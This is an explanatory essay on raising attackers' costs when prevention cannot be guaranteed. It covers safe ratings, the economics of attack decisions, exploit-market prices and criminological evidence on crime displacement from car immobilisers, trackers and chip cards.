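# Raising the cost of cyberattack when prevention cannot be guaranteed

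## What it means to make an attack costly

Cost imposition, in computer security, means making an attack more expensive, slower or riskier for the attacker, whether or not the defence blocks it. It matters to most defenders because they cannot count on keeping everyone out. Sridhar and Cilluffo write in *How the Economics of Cybersecurity Favor Attackers* that the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received reports of 850,000 crimes in 2023, with losses of more than $13 billion. Volt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese state, has infiltrated American communications, energy, transport and water systems. Developers of advanced AI have a similar problem, since a trained model is a set of files that a thief can copy and run.

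A defender can try to keep every attacker out, whatever they spend, or can try to make attacks cost so much that attackers expect to lose by them, even though an attack may well succeed. Keeping everyone out is plainly better where it is possible, but it is hard to know that one has achieved it. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, an early and influential survey of computer security, called the prevention of all unauthorized use a "negative" requirement, because proving that a system meets it requires showing that its designers anticipated every possible threat. Nobody knew how to build a system without flaws, they wrote, so they offered design principles that make flaws fewer and less serious. Raising the attacker's cost is a less ambitious goal, but a defender can at least try to measure that cost, as the makers of safes have long done.

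### Safes and the minutes they buy

No safe is impenetrable. *Safecracking for the computer scientist* (Blaze, 2004) explains that buyers compare safes by how long they should take to open, what resources that requires and what evidence it leaves. It reports that the top categories of Underwriters Laboratories, the main American testing body, are for only 15, 30 and 60 minutes. The class names in ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011) indicate how each safe is tested. A TL-15 safe is tested with tools on its door and front, while a TXTL-60X6 safe is also tested with torches and explosives, and on its body as well as its door. The minutes are "net working time", which runs only while the testers have their tools on the safe. For a TL-30 safe, two testers get 30 such minutes, according to American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide*.

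A safe rated for half an hour may resist a burglar for longer, because the testers work in a laboratory with good equipment and full knowledge of the design, which a burglar lacks. Blaze notes that a government container rated at zero minutes against force may still take an hour or longer to open in the field. He also warns against treating the rating as a guaranteed minimum, because a tool that nobody had at the time of the test can sharply reduce the time needed. Anderson (2020) gives an example in *Locks and Alarms*, a chapter of his textbook on security engineering. The typical bank vault is certified for ten minutes, but a fire department with a modern angle grinder can get through in two.

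Delay helps only if someone comes to stop the attacker. The US Department of Defense's building standard, *Design to Resist Forced Entry* (2020), therefore has designers establish response times before they decide how much delay the walls and doors must provide. Attackers may also try to prevent that response. The burglars who robbed a safe deposit company in London's Hatton Garden in 2015 drilled through 20 inches of concrete, but they also tampered with the security system and jammed the alarm signal. They left with £14 million in diamonds.

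Being noticed is also a cost to an attacker, and governments that store secrets care about it. Their ratings distinguish forced entry, which leaves obvious damage, from covert entry, which leaves traces that only an expert inspection would find, and from surreptitious entry, which leaves none. A Class 5 container must resist forced entry for 10 minutes, covert entry for 30 minutes and surreptitious entry for 20 hours, according to the DoD Lock Program's *Introduction to GSA approved Security Containers*. Class 6, the usual choice for classified papers, has the same covert and surreptitious requirements but no forced-entry requirement. Forced entry matters less for papers because a stolen plan loses much of its value once its owner knows about the theft and changes it, whereas a stolen weapon is dangerous even if its owner misses it at once. The June 2026 purchasing guide from the GSA (2026),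 the agency that buys for the US government, still requires approved containers or vaults for all classified national security information.

### The work factor

Saltzer and Schroeder took a principle called the work factor from physical security. The designer compares the cost of getting round a mechanism with the resources of a potential attacker. Their example is a four-letter password, which has 26⁴, or 456,976, possibilities. Somebody typing one guess every five seconds at a terminal would need about 26 days without a break to try them all. A large computer making a million guesses a second, which they thought plausible for industrial espionage or military targets, would finish in under half a second. The password's strength therefore depends on the attacker.

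Even where one can count the guesses, the obvious count may overstate the protection. A safe with 100 marks on its dial and a three-number combination nominally has a million combinations, but Blaze shows that as few as 51,200 differ in practice, because many locks accept a near miss and most restrict the last number. If the owner also follows a typical manufacturer's advice on choosing a "good" combination, 22,330 remain. Commercially available robots can search most three-number locks overnight or over a weekend.

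Saltzer and Schroeder said that the principle applies "only imperfectly" to computers. Many protections cannot be defeated by systematic guessing, so the attacker waits for a hardware failure or searches for a programming mistake, and nobody can reliably estimate how long that will take. Safes with electronic locks now have the same problem. *Hacking Electronic Safes* (Schneier, 2025) reports that two researchers, Omo and Rowley, found two ways to open safes fitted with Securam Prologic locks. One exploits an unlocking method meant for locksmiths and needs no special hardware, so the door's resistance to drilling gives no protection against it. Securam planned to update its locks by the end of 2025 but not to patch those it had already sold.

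Anderson makes the same point with a $10 million vault that holds $100 million of diamonds. A thief empties it by entering a false delivery order in the computer system and sending a courier to reception. The cost of an attack is the cost of the cheapest way in, including any the defender has not thought of, so estimates based on the strongest defense will usually be too high.

### Kinds of cost and kinds of attacker

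An attack takes money, labour and time. Money buys equipment, servers and sometimes a zero-day, which is a software flaw that the vendor does not yet know of or has not fixed. The DoD Lock Program accounts for labour by stating some of its container requirements in man-hours and man-minutes. Time is separate from labour. Two burglars might share 20 man-hours of drilling and finish in ten hours, but they cannot both turn the same dial. Work that has to be done one step after another therefore helps the defender against a rich attacker, who cannot speed it up by hiring more people.

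Exposure is the risk that an attempt reveals the theft or the attacker's identity or methods. Attackers also forgo other targets. A team that works on one company for three months cannot use that time to attack another, so the cost of the attack includes whatever the team would have earned there.

How much these costs matter depends on the attacker. Anderson wants engineers to ask, "Secure against whom and in what environment?", and he illustrates the possible answers with four imaginary burglars borrowed from a US Army expert. Derek is a 19-year-old addict looking for something to sell. Charlie, who has seven convictions, steals from small shops and suburban houses. Bruno is a highly skilled art thief. Abdurrahman leads a dozen agents, most of them with military training, and his government gives him weapons, explosives and PhD-level technical support.

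Three types of attacker are enough for cyberattacks. An opportunist, like Derek or Charlie, will take any target that is easy and pays. A targeted criminal, like Bruno, chooses a victim for what it holds but still works for profit. A state attacker is a government's intelligence or military service, or a group working for one. Lukasik (2005), in *Imposing Costs on Cyber Attackers*, a paper for the US Defense Department, observed that the targets of state-supported groups are predictable because they depend on who the state's adversaries and competitors are, while groups working for profit will look for customers anywhere in the world. Forgone targets therefore matter a great deal to an opportunist, who has thousands of alternatives, and much less to a state that wants one particular secret.

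### The attack condition

A simple inequality brings these costs together. A rational attacker attacks when

**pG > C + qF**

Here p is the chance that the attack succeeds and G is what the attacker gains if it does, so pG is the expected gain. C is the cost of mounting the attack, with money, labour, time and forgone targets all converted into one sum. q is the chance of being punished and F is the size of the penalty, so qF is the expected penalty. Exposure mostly affects q, but any tools the attacker has to discard after discovery count towards C.

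The reasoning comes from the economics of crime, particularly Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which treated offenders as people who weigh gains against expected punishment. This reasoning is rough because it assumes that attackers know the odds, or at least guess them without bias, and that they care only about average outcomes. Anderson points out that not all intruders are rational. More formal models of the attacker's return relax some of these assumptions, but the inequality is enough to show what a defender can try to change.

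The following figures for a criminal and a state are illustrative. The state's expected penalty is set at zero to keep the comparison simple.

| | Criminal | State |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success (p) | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Gain (G) | $500,000 | $1 billion |
| Expected gain (pG) | $150,000 | $100 million |
| Cost (C) | $50,000 | $20 million |
| Expected penalty (qF) | $50,000 (0.05 × $1 million) | $0 |
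| Expected profit | $50,000 | $80 million |
| Expected profit if C doubles | $0 | $60 million |

The criminal attacks when C is $50,000. When C doubles to $100,000, the two sides of the inequality are equal at $150,000 and the criminal breaks even, so any further cost would turn the attack into an expected loss. The state still expects to gain $60 million after its costs double. Its costs would have to rise fivefold, to $100 million, for it to break even.

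A 5 percent chance of a penalty is probably an overestimate. Sridhar and Cilluffo cite an estimate that American police arrested and charged somebody in less than 1 percent of cybercrimes in 2018, compared with more than 18 percent of property crimes. A theft of half a million dollars may attract more police attention than the average online fraud, so the chance for this criminal could be higher. But if q is 0.01, the expected penalty falls to $10,000, and doubling C is no longer enough, because the criminal still expects a profit of $40,000.

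The inequality also covers attackers who keep trying. Suppose each attempt has the same chance p of success, regardless of earlier attempts, and the prize stays in place. The attacker then needs 1/p attempts on average, at an expected total cost of (C + qF)/p, which is less than G exactly when pG is more than C + qF. The state in the example would need ten attempts on average and spend $200 million for a secret worth $1 billion. A low chance of success is therefore no protection in itself, because it only multiplies the attacker's expected cost. Lukasik worried about the "free" attack, which carries no penalty and can be repeated until it works. At a 1 percent chance per attempt, a hundred free attempts produce at least one success 63 percent of the time.

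### Four quantities a defender can change

Exclusion means p = 0, so the condition fails for every attacker, however large the prize. If p is above zero, the defender can try to change p, G, C or qF.

Fixing flaws before attackers find them lowers p. Taking a machine off open networks raises C, since the attacker must either give up on it or, as Lukasik suggests, place an agent inside the building. Other measures reduce G without changing the attacker's costs. Lukasik calls these "profit-reducing" and includes cutting off a theft in progress and replacing real files with false ones. Changing a plan after it is stolen also reduces G, but the owner must first discover the theft. Saltzer and Schroeder thought it difficult to guarantee discovery in computers because a clever intruder can erase the records. Arrests and sanctions raise qF. Strategists call it deterrence by denial when attackers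 hold back because they expect an attack to fail or cost too much, and deterrence by punishment when they hold back because of the penalty.

Modest changes are enough to deter the criminal in the example. Cutting p from 0.3 to 0.2, doubling q to 0.1, or reducing the gain to about $333,000 would each remove the expected profit. The state attacks until p falls to 0.02 or the gain falls to $200 million. Combining measures helps because a lower p shrinks the expected gain that must cover the attacker's other costs. If the defender halves p and doubles C, the criminal expects to lose $75,000, but the state still expects a profit of $10 million.

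One security measure can also affect different quantities for different attackers. Prompt patching closes the known flaws an opportunist relies on, and may bring that attacker's p close to zero. A state can buy or find a zero-day, so for the state the same patch mainly increases C. An increase of $50,000 would wipe out the criminal's whole profit, but only 1/1,600 of the state's expected profit.

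The opportunist may give up at a lower added cost than the inequality suggests, because the figures in the table leave out what the criminal could earn from other targets. If attacking another company would bring in $40,000 for the same effort, adding a little over $10,000 to the cost of the original attack is enough to make that company the better choice, even though the original attack would still be profitable.

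The attack condition compares an attack's cost with its gains, but leaves out whether the attacker can afford it. Saltzer and Schroeder's work factor captures this by comparing the cost with the attacker's resources. A criminal with $30,000 cannot mount a $50,000 attack, however good the odds, unless somebody lends the difference. A defender can therefore stop a poor attacker by raising the cost above what the attacker can spend, even if the prize is worth far more. Against a state that can easily spend $20 million, the cost has to exceed what the secret is worth.

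## Models of what an attack returns to the attacker

Many thieves attack more than one target, because a flaw in widely used software lets them into every organisation that runs it. The attack condition considers only one target. A company with $50,000 worth stealing is not necessarily safe if finding a new flaw in its software would cost $1 million, because a thief who can use the flaw on dozens of companies may still make money. *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?* (Schechter and Smith, 2003) models such thieves to work out how secure a common product must be to make theft unprofitable.

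### One flaw and many victims

A serial thief, in their terms, uses the same flaw to rob one victim after another. Each theft earns pG − qF on average: the expected gain less the expected penalty. But each use of the flaw also carries some chance, d, of revealing it to defenders, who then fix it everywhere. The thief can expect 1/d thefts before that happens, so the flaw is worth

**V = (pG − qF) / d**

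Searching for a flaw pays if V is more than the search costs.

Suppose each theft has an 80 percent chance of yielding $50,000 and a 1 percent chance of a $1 million penalty, so it is worth $30,000 on average. If each theft also has a 2 percent chance of exposing the software flaw it relies on, the thief can expect 50 thefts. The flaw is then worth $1.5 million, and spending $1 million to find it is a good investment. If the chance of exposure doubles to 4 percent, the flaw's value falls to $750,000 and the search is no longer profitable, even though each theft is no more likely to be blocked or punished. Halving the chance of success instead would reduce the value to $500,000, because the expected gain would halve while the expected penalty stayed the same.

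A victim who discovers how the thief got in, and tells others, therefore lowers the return on every later theft. Schechter and Smith argue that a reputation for sharing such information makes an organisation a less attractive target. They cite a study which found that burglars were less likely to rob households that looked likely to report the crime. This evidence is only suggestive, because such households may differ from others in many ways. Schechter and Smith also expected custom-built detection tools to work better than packaged ones, which a thief can buy and practise against.

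The weakest assumption is that the thefts stop once the flaw is exposed. They stop only if everyone installs the fix, and the paper mentions a case study of how slowly users patched a serious flaw in Apache, a program that runs websites. Where patching is slow, the thief commits more than 1/d thefts.

A parallel thief avoids this problem by automating the attack and hitting many victims before a fix exists. However, each additional target adds a little risk of losing everything, since one alarm may lead to an arrest or to a clean-up before the thief has collected. If every target holds the same amount and adds 0.1 percentage points of risk, the thief does best by attacking about 500 of them, with a one-half chance of keeping the loot. Doubling the added risk cuts the best number of targets to about 250 and halves the expected takings. The added risk is smallest where all the victims use the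 same defences, because an attack that gets past one gets past the rest. Schechter and Smith therefore recommend varied defences.

### Attackers who can compare targets

When targets differ, an organisation also wants to be late in the thief's order of targets, because the spree may end before the thief reaches it. Its influence over that order depends on what the thief can see. *Understanding and Influencing Attackers' Decisions* (Nizovtsev and Cremonini, 2006) compares attackers who know how well each target is protected with attackers who do not. If attackers know this and can switch targets, a security measure makes attacks on its owner fail more often and also leads attackers to put less effort into them, because weaker systems offer a better return.

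In a simple example, two similar companies each face 100 attacks a year, and one in ten succeeds. One company improves its security so that one in twenty succeeds. If attackers cannot tell the companies apart, the improved company suffers five successful attacks instead of ten. If they can, and 60 of its 100 attacks move to the other company, it suffers two, while the other company suffers 16. A company that counts only the lower success rate, and not the attacks that move elsewhere, will spend less on security than it should. The number of attacks that actually move has to be measured, because the model cannot determine it.

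Nizovtsev and Cremonini also found that owners of well-protected systems have more reason to reveal their security, while owners of poorly protected ones prefer to hide it. In a later paper, *Risks and Benefits of Signaling Information System Characteristics to Strategic Attackers* (2009), they showed that owners of strong targets can deter attackers by signaling their security. The signal has to be difficult to fake. An attacker learns nothing from a company's claim on its website that it takes security seriously, because any company can write that. The model concerns attackers who want money and can get it elsewhere, unlike a state that is after one company's secret.

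### Why many weak targets escape

Attackers often cannot see who is weak. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) uses this to explain why so few ordinary internet users become victims. In one survey, 20 percent of people had used a pet's name or a significant date as a password, yet estimates put the share who had an account hijacked at below 5 percent a year. If attackers always found each person's weakest point, far more people should have been victims.

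Their explanation is that an attacker who goes after a whole population has to make money on average, with all the failures counted. The expected profit is

**(1 − s) × (sum of pG over everyone attacked) − C**

where s is the chance that a bank or other service provider stops the fraud, and C is the cost of reaching all those people. A few easy victims do not make the attack worthwhile if the attacker has to pay to try everyone else as well.

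Guessing bank passwords from dogs' names shows how quickly the return shrinks. Suppose that 1 percent of people use their dog's name as their bank password, and that a program can find the dog's name for 1 percent of people and the bank username for 1 percent. An attacker who investigates a million people will get into one account on average. If 100 attackers have the same idea, they all get into the same account, and each can expect a hundredth of the money in it. If the account holds $100, each attacker can expect $1 for investigating a million people.

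The person with the guessable password escapes because too few others made the same mistake. Florêncio and Herley conclude that people can get away with being careless as long as they are careless in different ways, which is close to Schechter and Smith's case for varied defences. But in Schechter and Smith's earlier model, thieves have no running costs and are held back by the fear of being caught, whereas Florêncio and Herley consider the risk of arrest negligible for internet attackers and think costs are the main limit. Given how few cybercrimes lead to a charge, Florêncio and Herley are probably right about most online fraud.

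*Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2014) calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of people attacked adds very little to its cost. Spam and computer worms are scalable. An attack that needs labour for each victim, such as a message based on research into the recipient, is not scalable, because its cost grows in proportion to the number of people attacked.

| | Mass email | Researched message |
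|---|---|---|
| People attacked | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Cost | $5,000 in total | $50 each, $50,000 in total |
| Chance of success per person | 0.01% | 5% |
| Gain per success | $100 | $500 |
| Total gain | $10,000 | $25,000 |
| Profit | $5,000 | −$25,000 |
| Profit with twice as many people | $15,000 | −$50,000 |

The researched message succeeds 500 times as often as the mass email and brings in five times as much per success, but it loses money, and the loss grows with each message sent. It is profitable only against people worth over $1,000 each to the attacker. The two attacks also respond to different defences. Adding one cent to the cost of each mass email would cost the attacker $10,000 more and turn the profit into a loss, but a cent barely affects an attacker who spends $50 per person. A spam filter that halved the success rate would also wipe out the mass emailer's profit.

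The attacker who works by hand must therefore find the valuable people without investigating everyone. Herley argued in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) that this requires value to be visible and held by few people. In the later paper he calculated that if one person in 10,000 would be profitable, and the attacker needs one success in 20 attempts, he has to find a sign that is 500 times as common among profitable people as among the rest. Even after decades of development, mammograms flag women with cancer only about 14.5 times as often as women without it.

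Getting into an account does not produce money by itself either. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves use "money mules", people who receive a transfer and send the money on irreversibly. A mule is useful only once or twice. Herley concludes that the supply of mules limits this kind of theft more than the supply of stolen passwords does. If so, banks may prevent more theft by making mules harder to recruit or use than customers can by choosing better passwords.

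Field data fit the idea that attackers are selective. Allodi (2018) reports that a few software flaws carry several orders of magnitude more risk than most others. But both those data and the model mainly describe untargeted attacks. Florêncio and Herley explicitly exclude attackers who want one particular victim or who are not after money. An attacker who has already chosen a company does not need a sign that it is valuable. The line between the two columns can also move, because software that researches each victim automatically, as AI increasingly can, makes the second kind of attack scalable.

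### What exploits sell for

All these models need a figure for the attacker's costs, and one possible source is the market for exploits, the programs or techniques that make use of a flaw. Schechter and Smith measured a system's security by the cost of acquiring a way in, and for some systems brokers publish what they will pay. Zerodium, which buys exploits and resells them to governments, issued a price list in November 2015. Its chief executive had said that the first rule of the business was never to discuss prices publicly, according to Security Affairs' *Zerodium price list for secret Hacking methods*.

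The highest prices are for exploits that take over a phone. The table gives published prices for iPhones.

| Year | Publisher | Price for an iPhone exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | *Forbes* (estimated range) | $100,000–250,000 |
| 2015 | Zerodium | $500,000 |
| 2019 | Zerodium | $2 million |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | $5–7 million |
| 2026 | Crowdfense | up to $7 million |

The figures up to 2019 come from *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), an anonymous compilation of about 150 prices. SC Media reported the 2024 offers by Crowdfense, a broker in Dubai, and the 2026 figure comes from *Failure got cheap*, by the blogger lucavauda. The top price rose 28-fold between 2012 and 2024, or about 32 percent a year, though the exploits are not identical; the 2019 price, for example, was for one that works without the victim clicking on anything. SecurityWeek's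 *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits* reported that Crowdfense offered more, up to $9 million, for an exploit deliverable by text message without a click. In August 2025, TechCrunch reported that a new company was offering $20 million for tools that could hack any smartphone.

These are offers, and actual sale prices are usually much lower. The security researcher Charlie Miller reported in 2007 that he had sold a Linux flaw to a US government agency for $50,000. The agency had first offered $80,000 if the exploit worked on a particular version, and another agency had offered $10,000. Emails leaked in 2015 from Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company, show that it paid about $40,000 each for several Adobe Flash exploits, without exclusive rights. It bought a Windows exploit for $95,000 after the seller had asked for $150,000.

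*Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* estimates that brokers pay 30 to 70 percent of their advertised maximum, so a $7 million offer means roughly $2 million to $5 million. It also reports a much larger gap for the Russian broker Operation Zero, which publicly offered up to $20 million for an exploit that takes over a phone. Operation Zero paid $1.3 million for eight exploits that Peter Williams, a manager at an American defence contractor, had stolen from his employer. The paper concludes that the advertised price was more than 120 times the real price per exploit. The general estimate is a better guide, because the eight exploits were stolen and taking over a phone usually requires several exploits together.

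A buyer also has to spread the price over the time that the exploit works. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), published by the research organisation RAND, studied more than 200 zero-day exploits and found that they and the flaws behind them lasted 6.9 years on average before public disclosure. Outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 percent of the flaws in a given stockpile in a year. Once researchers had found a usable flaw, they needed a median of 22 days to write a working exploit. A buyer who pays $5 million for an exploit that lasts 6.9 years pays about $725,000 a year for access to every phone it works on. The average can mislead, since a quarter of the flaws lasted less than about a year and a half and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. The exploits also came from a single group of researchers, so those in other stockpiles may last for more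 or less time.

### What a rising price shows

Better defence probably explains part of the rise in prices. If phones have fewer flaws, or if an attacker needs to combine more of them to gain control, researchers must work longer on each exploit and will ask for more. Zerodium's offer for Android overtook its offer for the iPhone in September 2019, after Google had spent several years strengthening Android's security.

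More demand would push prices up in the same way, even if phones were no harder to break into. Roberts, Graham and Renwick-Archibold (2026) write in *Mythical Beasts* that many states turn to the open market for hacking capabilities, and phones now hold more of what those states want to know. Secrecy also adds to the price, because a buyer who wants exclusive use must pay for the sales that the researcher gives up. The rewards that software makers offer for reporting flaws raise it too, because a researcher who could collect one legally will want more from a broker. Brokers' commissions matter less, since at about 15 percent they cannot explain a 28-fold rise.

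The number of sales would help to separate these explanations, because it should fall if exploits have become harder to make and rise if demand has grown. But brokers publish only prices. Their maximum offers are also advertising, and a broker can announce $20 million without ever paying it. The offers do not follow costs closely either. lucavauda notes that Crowdfense's top offers were still as high in 2026, even though AI had made flaws much cheaper to find.

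Even an accurate price for a phone exploit is a poor guide to the cost of breaking into a company, because attackers can use something cheaper. Trend Micro's *How State Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* argues that exploits for edge devices, the firewalls and similar equipment that connect a network to the internet, are cheap for the access they give. Trend Micro sells security products, but the argument is plausible. Many attackers do not need a zero-day. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Risks of Managing a Purchased Cyber Arsenal*, even mature cyber commands and intelligence organisations mainly use known exploits.

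Some operations cost far more than the exploits in them. Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, is the best-studied case. Press estimates put the program at about $20 million and the whole operation, including human spies, at between $300 million and $1 billion. Slayton (2017), in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, compared the costs to both sides and concluded that Stuxnet very likely cost the attackers much more than it cost Iran, which contradicts the common belief that attack in cyberspace is always cheaper than defence. But she also judged the benefits each side perceived to be about a hundred times greater than its costs, so costs probably had little influence on what either side decided. If so, making Stuxnet ten times as expensive would not have stopped it.

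### Choosing measures without knowing the costs

All of these models require numbers that defenders do not have. A company rarely knows who might attack it, what those attackers would pay for an exploit or what its files are worth to them. Schechter and Smith said that users of another group's formula for timing patches would probably have to guess its inputs, and much the same is true of Schechter and Smith's own model. A defender who makes up values for p, G and q can get almost any answer.

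The usual reply is that choosing between security measures may require only relative costs. If two measures have the same price, and one would add three weeks of work to an attack while the other would add three days of the same kind of work, the first is better whatever the attacker pays per day. A company can estimate such differences by hiring testers to break in and timing them, as laboratories do with safes. Some comparisons in the serial-theft model also need no dollar figures, because doubling the chance of exposure halves the value of a flaw whether the loot is $5,000 or $5 million.

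The reply works less well when the measures affect different quantities. Suppose a company can either halve the attacker's chance of success or add $50,000 to the cost of the attack. Halving the chance also halves the expected gain, so it is the better choice only if the expected gain is more than $100,000. To choose, the company needs at least a rough idea of what the attacker stands to gain. It also needs one to judge whether the best measure is enough to stop the attack, since a ranking shows only which measure is better.

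## Where attackers go when a target is hardened

An attacker who gives up on one company may attack another, or look for a different way into the same one. Criminologists use the term displacement for this shift to other targets, methods, times or places when one target becomes harder to attack. If every prevented attack reappeared elsewhere, defenders as a group would gain nothing from their spending on security. Economic models of target choice allow for displacement but cannot determine how large it is. Criminologists have measured it, mostly for crimes involving cars and houses.

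### Changing the situation instead of the offender

Situational crime prevention tries to reduce crime by changing the circumstances in which people commit it. Ronald Clarke and his colleagues began the work in the British government's criminological research department in the early 1970s, when most criminologists looked for the causes of crime in offenders' backgrounds. Cornish and Clarke's *Opportunities, Precipitators and Criminal Decisions* (2003) expanded an earlier list of 16 techniques to 25. Each technique aims to increase the effort a crime takes, increase its risks, reduce its rewards, reduce provocations or remove excuses. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention* gives examples such as steering locks to increase effort, neighbourhood watch to increase risk and unmarked bullion trucks to reduce rewards.

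Effort, risk and reward correspond to quantities in the attack condition. Requiring a code from an employee's phone as well as a password increases the effort, so C rises and p probably falls. Sending copies of logs to a machine that an intruder cannot reach prevents the intruder from erasing the evidence, so q rises. Encrypting customer records and keeping the key elsewhere reduces G, because a thief who copies the files cannot read them.

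The inequality leaves out provocations and excuses because it assumes that the attacker already wants something. Cornish and Clarke added provocations in response to the psychologist Richard Wortley, who argued that a situation can create the wish to offend as well as the chance. They agreed that this happens but doubted that it explains most crime. In computer security, provocation probably matters most for employees, since a foreign intelligence service needs none. An employee frustrated by a slow official system may start copying files to a private account.

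Critics of the approach said that it would only move crime around. *Opportunity makes the thief. Really?* (Clarke, 2012) describes the disagreement as being about whether opportunity causes crime. If it does, removing an opportunity should prevent some crimes altogether, but if it only affects where and when a determined offender acts, the same crimes will happen somewhere else. One early study found more vandalism on the parts of double-decker buses that the crew could not easily see, but Clarke concedes that this shows only where vandals chose to act. His own later finding, that the risk of theft was 225 times higher for a car in a public car park than for one in its owner's garage, seems open to the same objection. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers have to change the opportunity and then check whether the crimes moved elsewhere.

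They have several places to look, since offenders can respond in different ways:

| What the offender changes | Car theft | Computer attack |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Steals an older car with no immobiliser | Attacks a company that has not patched |
| Method | Steals the key first | Tricks an employee instead of guessing passwords |
| Place | Steals the same model in the next state | Uses copied cards in another country |
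| Time | Waits until the guard goes home | Attacks during a holiday |
| Type of crime | Steals motorcycles | Sells stolen data instead of demanding a ransom |

Protecting some targets can also reduce crime against unprotected ones, usually because offenders do not know exactly where the protection ends. This effect is called diffusion of benefits. In Liverpool, for example, 3,178 lockable gates closed off the alleys behind terraced houses. Clarke reports that the gates saved £1.86 in burglary costs for every pound spent in the first year, and that burglary also fell in nearby streets without gates.

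### How often crime moves

Guerette and Bowers (2009) looked for displacement and diffusion of benefits in 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention. The evaluations contained 574 tests, because many of them checked several places or types of crime. Displacement appeared in 26 percent of the tests and diffusion in 27 percent. Of the 102 evaluations, 68 found no displacement, according to Clarke, and none found that it cancelled the whole gain. Guerette and Bowers could compare displaced crimes with prevented ones in only 13 evaluations, and in those displacement tended to be smaller than the gain.

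These percentages count tests, so they do not mean that 26 percent of prevented crimes moved. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* explains that two reviewers recorded whether each result was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and recommends using the figures only as a general guide. Evaluators can also miss displacement by looking in the wrong place, especially online, where an offender can move to a victim in any country. The review is good evidence that not all crime moves, but it gives little idea of how much cybercrime does.

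German motorcycle thefts show that hardening one target can greatly reduce thefts overall. After Germany began enforcing a motorcycle helmet law, anyone who stole a motorcycle on impulse was conspicuous without a helmet. Motorcycle thefts fell from 153,153 in 1980 to 54,208 in 1986. Car and bicycle thefts rose during the first few years, possibly because thieves switched to them. By 1986, however, bicycle thefts were below their 1980 level and car thefts were only about 6,000 above it, while motorcycle thefts had fallen by almost 99,000.

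### Immobilisers and hidden trackers

The most careful measurements come from car security. An electronic immobiliser prevents a thief from starting a car without its key, and the European Union made the device compulsory in new cars from October 1998. Van Ours and Vollaard (2013), in *The Engine Immobilizer*, used the rule as a natural experiment, because whether a car had an immobiliser now depended on its build date rather than on how worried its owner was about theft. They compared theft rates for 24 models in the Netherlands between 1995 and 2008, allowing for each car's age and the general trend in theft.

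Immobilisers cut the risk of theft by 72 percent for cars fitted with them. The risk for older cars without them rose by about 26 percent, though that estimate is imprecise. Van Ours and Vollaard subtracted the second figure from the first to get a net reduction of 46 percent, and elsewhere they put the average effect at about 50 percent. They calculated that preventing each theft cost about €1,500, far less than the benefit to society. Motorcycle theft had been falling since at least 1995, so thieves do not seem to have switched to motorcycles in large numbers.

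The subtraction is rough because the two percentages apply to different cars. Suppose thieves would steal 1,000 cars a year if none had an immobiliser, and that all cars are equally at risk. If half of them get one, thefts of those cars fall by 360 and thefts of the others rise by 130, so total theft falls by 23 percent. If nine in ten get one, and the risk to the rest still rises by 26 percent, total theft falls by 62 percent. Displacement therefore matters most while protection is spreading. An earlier comparison of steering locks is consistent with this: thieves moved to older cars in England, which required the locks only in new cars, while theft fell immediately and stayed down in Germany, which required them in all cars. A software maker has a similar choice when it can add a protection to new devices only or to every device already in use.

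Thieves could often tell which Dutch cars had immobilisers, because the number plate shows roughly how old a car is. They could not see which American cars had Lojack, a hidden radio transmitter that is activated when the owner reports a theft and leads searchers to the car. Any owner could buy one, and cars that had it carried no sticker. In *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (1998), Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt found that car theft fell sharply where Lojack became available, even though only about 2 percent of cars had it. NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* gives the declines as 50 percent in Boston, 35 percent in Newark and almost 20 percent in the Los Angeles area. Other changes in those cities may account for part of these declines.

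A small number of trackers can have a large effect because professional thieves handle many cars. If 2 percent of cars carry a tracker, a workshop that dismantles 50 stolen cars chosen at random has a 64 percent chance of receiving at least one with a tracker, which may lead the police there. A thief who cannot tell which cars have trackers has to treat all of them as risky, so owners without a tracker benefit too.

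Lojack had a different effect in Mexico, where its distributor agreed to supply only Ford. Ford installed it in certain new models in certain states and advertised which ones. *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2008) found that thefts of the equipped models fell by about 55 percent, but that most of the averted thefts were replaced by thefts in neighbouring states. The increase there was largest for the models that came with Lojack in the protected states. Within the protected states, thefts of other cars did not change significantly. An evaluation confined to those states would have found a large fall in theft and no displacement.

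The Mexican results also suggest that protection need not cover every target. Many owners stopped paying for the tracking service after the free first year, and only 40 percent of the cars still had it at three years old. Thefts stayed about as low as when every car was covered. Thieves could recognise the model but could not tell which owners had cancelled.

Visible protection therefore tends to move thieves on, while hidden protection can lower theft for everyone. Gonzalez-Navarro notes that an American tracker benefited other car owners about ten times as much as it benefited the buyer, so people buy fewer than would be best for society. A company choosing between security measures has the same reason to prefer the ones that attackers can see. An attacker can see that a login page demands a second code, and may leave for a company whose page does not. It is much harder to see from outside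 whether someone is watching the logs. If attackers know that a few companies watch closely, but not which ones, all companies gain some protection from the few that pay for monitoring.

### Cards, phones and warning banners

Payment card fraud is the most familiar case of displacement in computer crime. A magnetic stripe holds fixed data that a thief can copy onto a blank card. A chip produces a new code for each purchase, so copied data are not enough to make a working duplicate. But the chip does not protect purchases made by typing the card number into a website. After banks introduced chip cards, thieves turned from counterfeit cards in local shops to stolen card numbers online, and used copied stripes in countries where machines still accepted them. It is hard to say how much of the rise in online fraud was displacement, because people were also buying more online, which would have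 increased fraud anyway.

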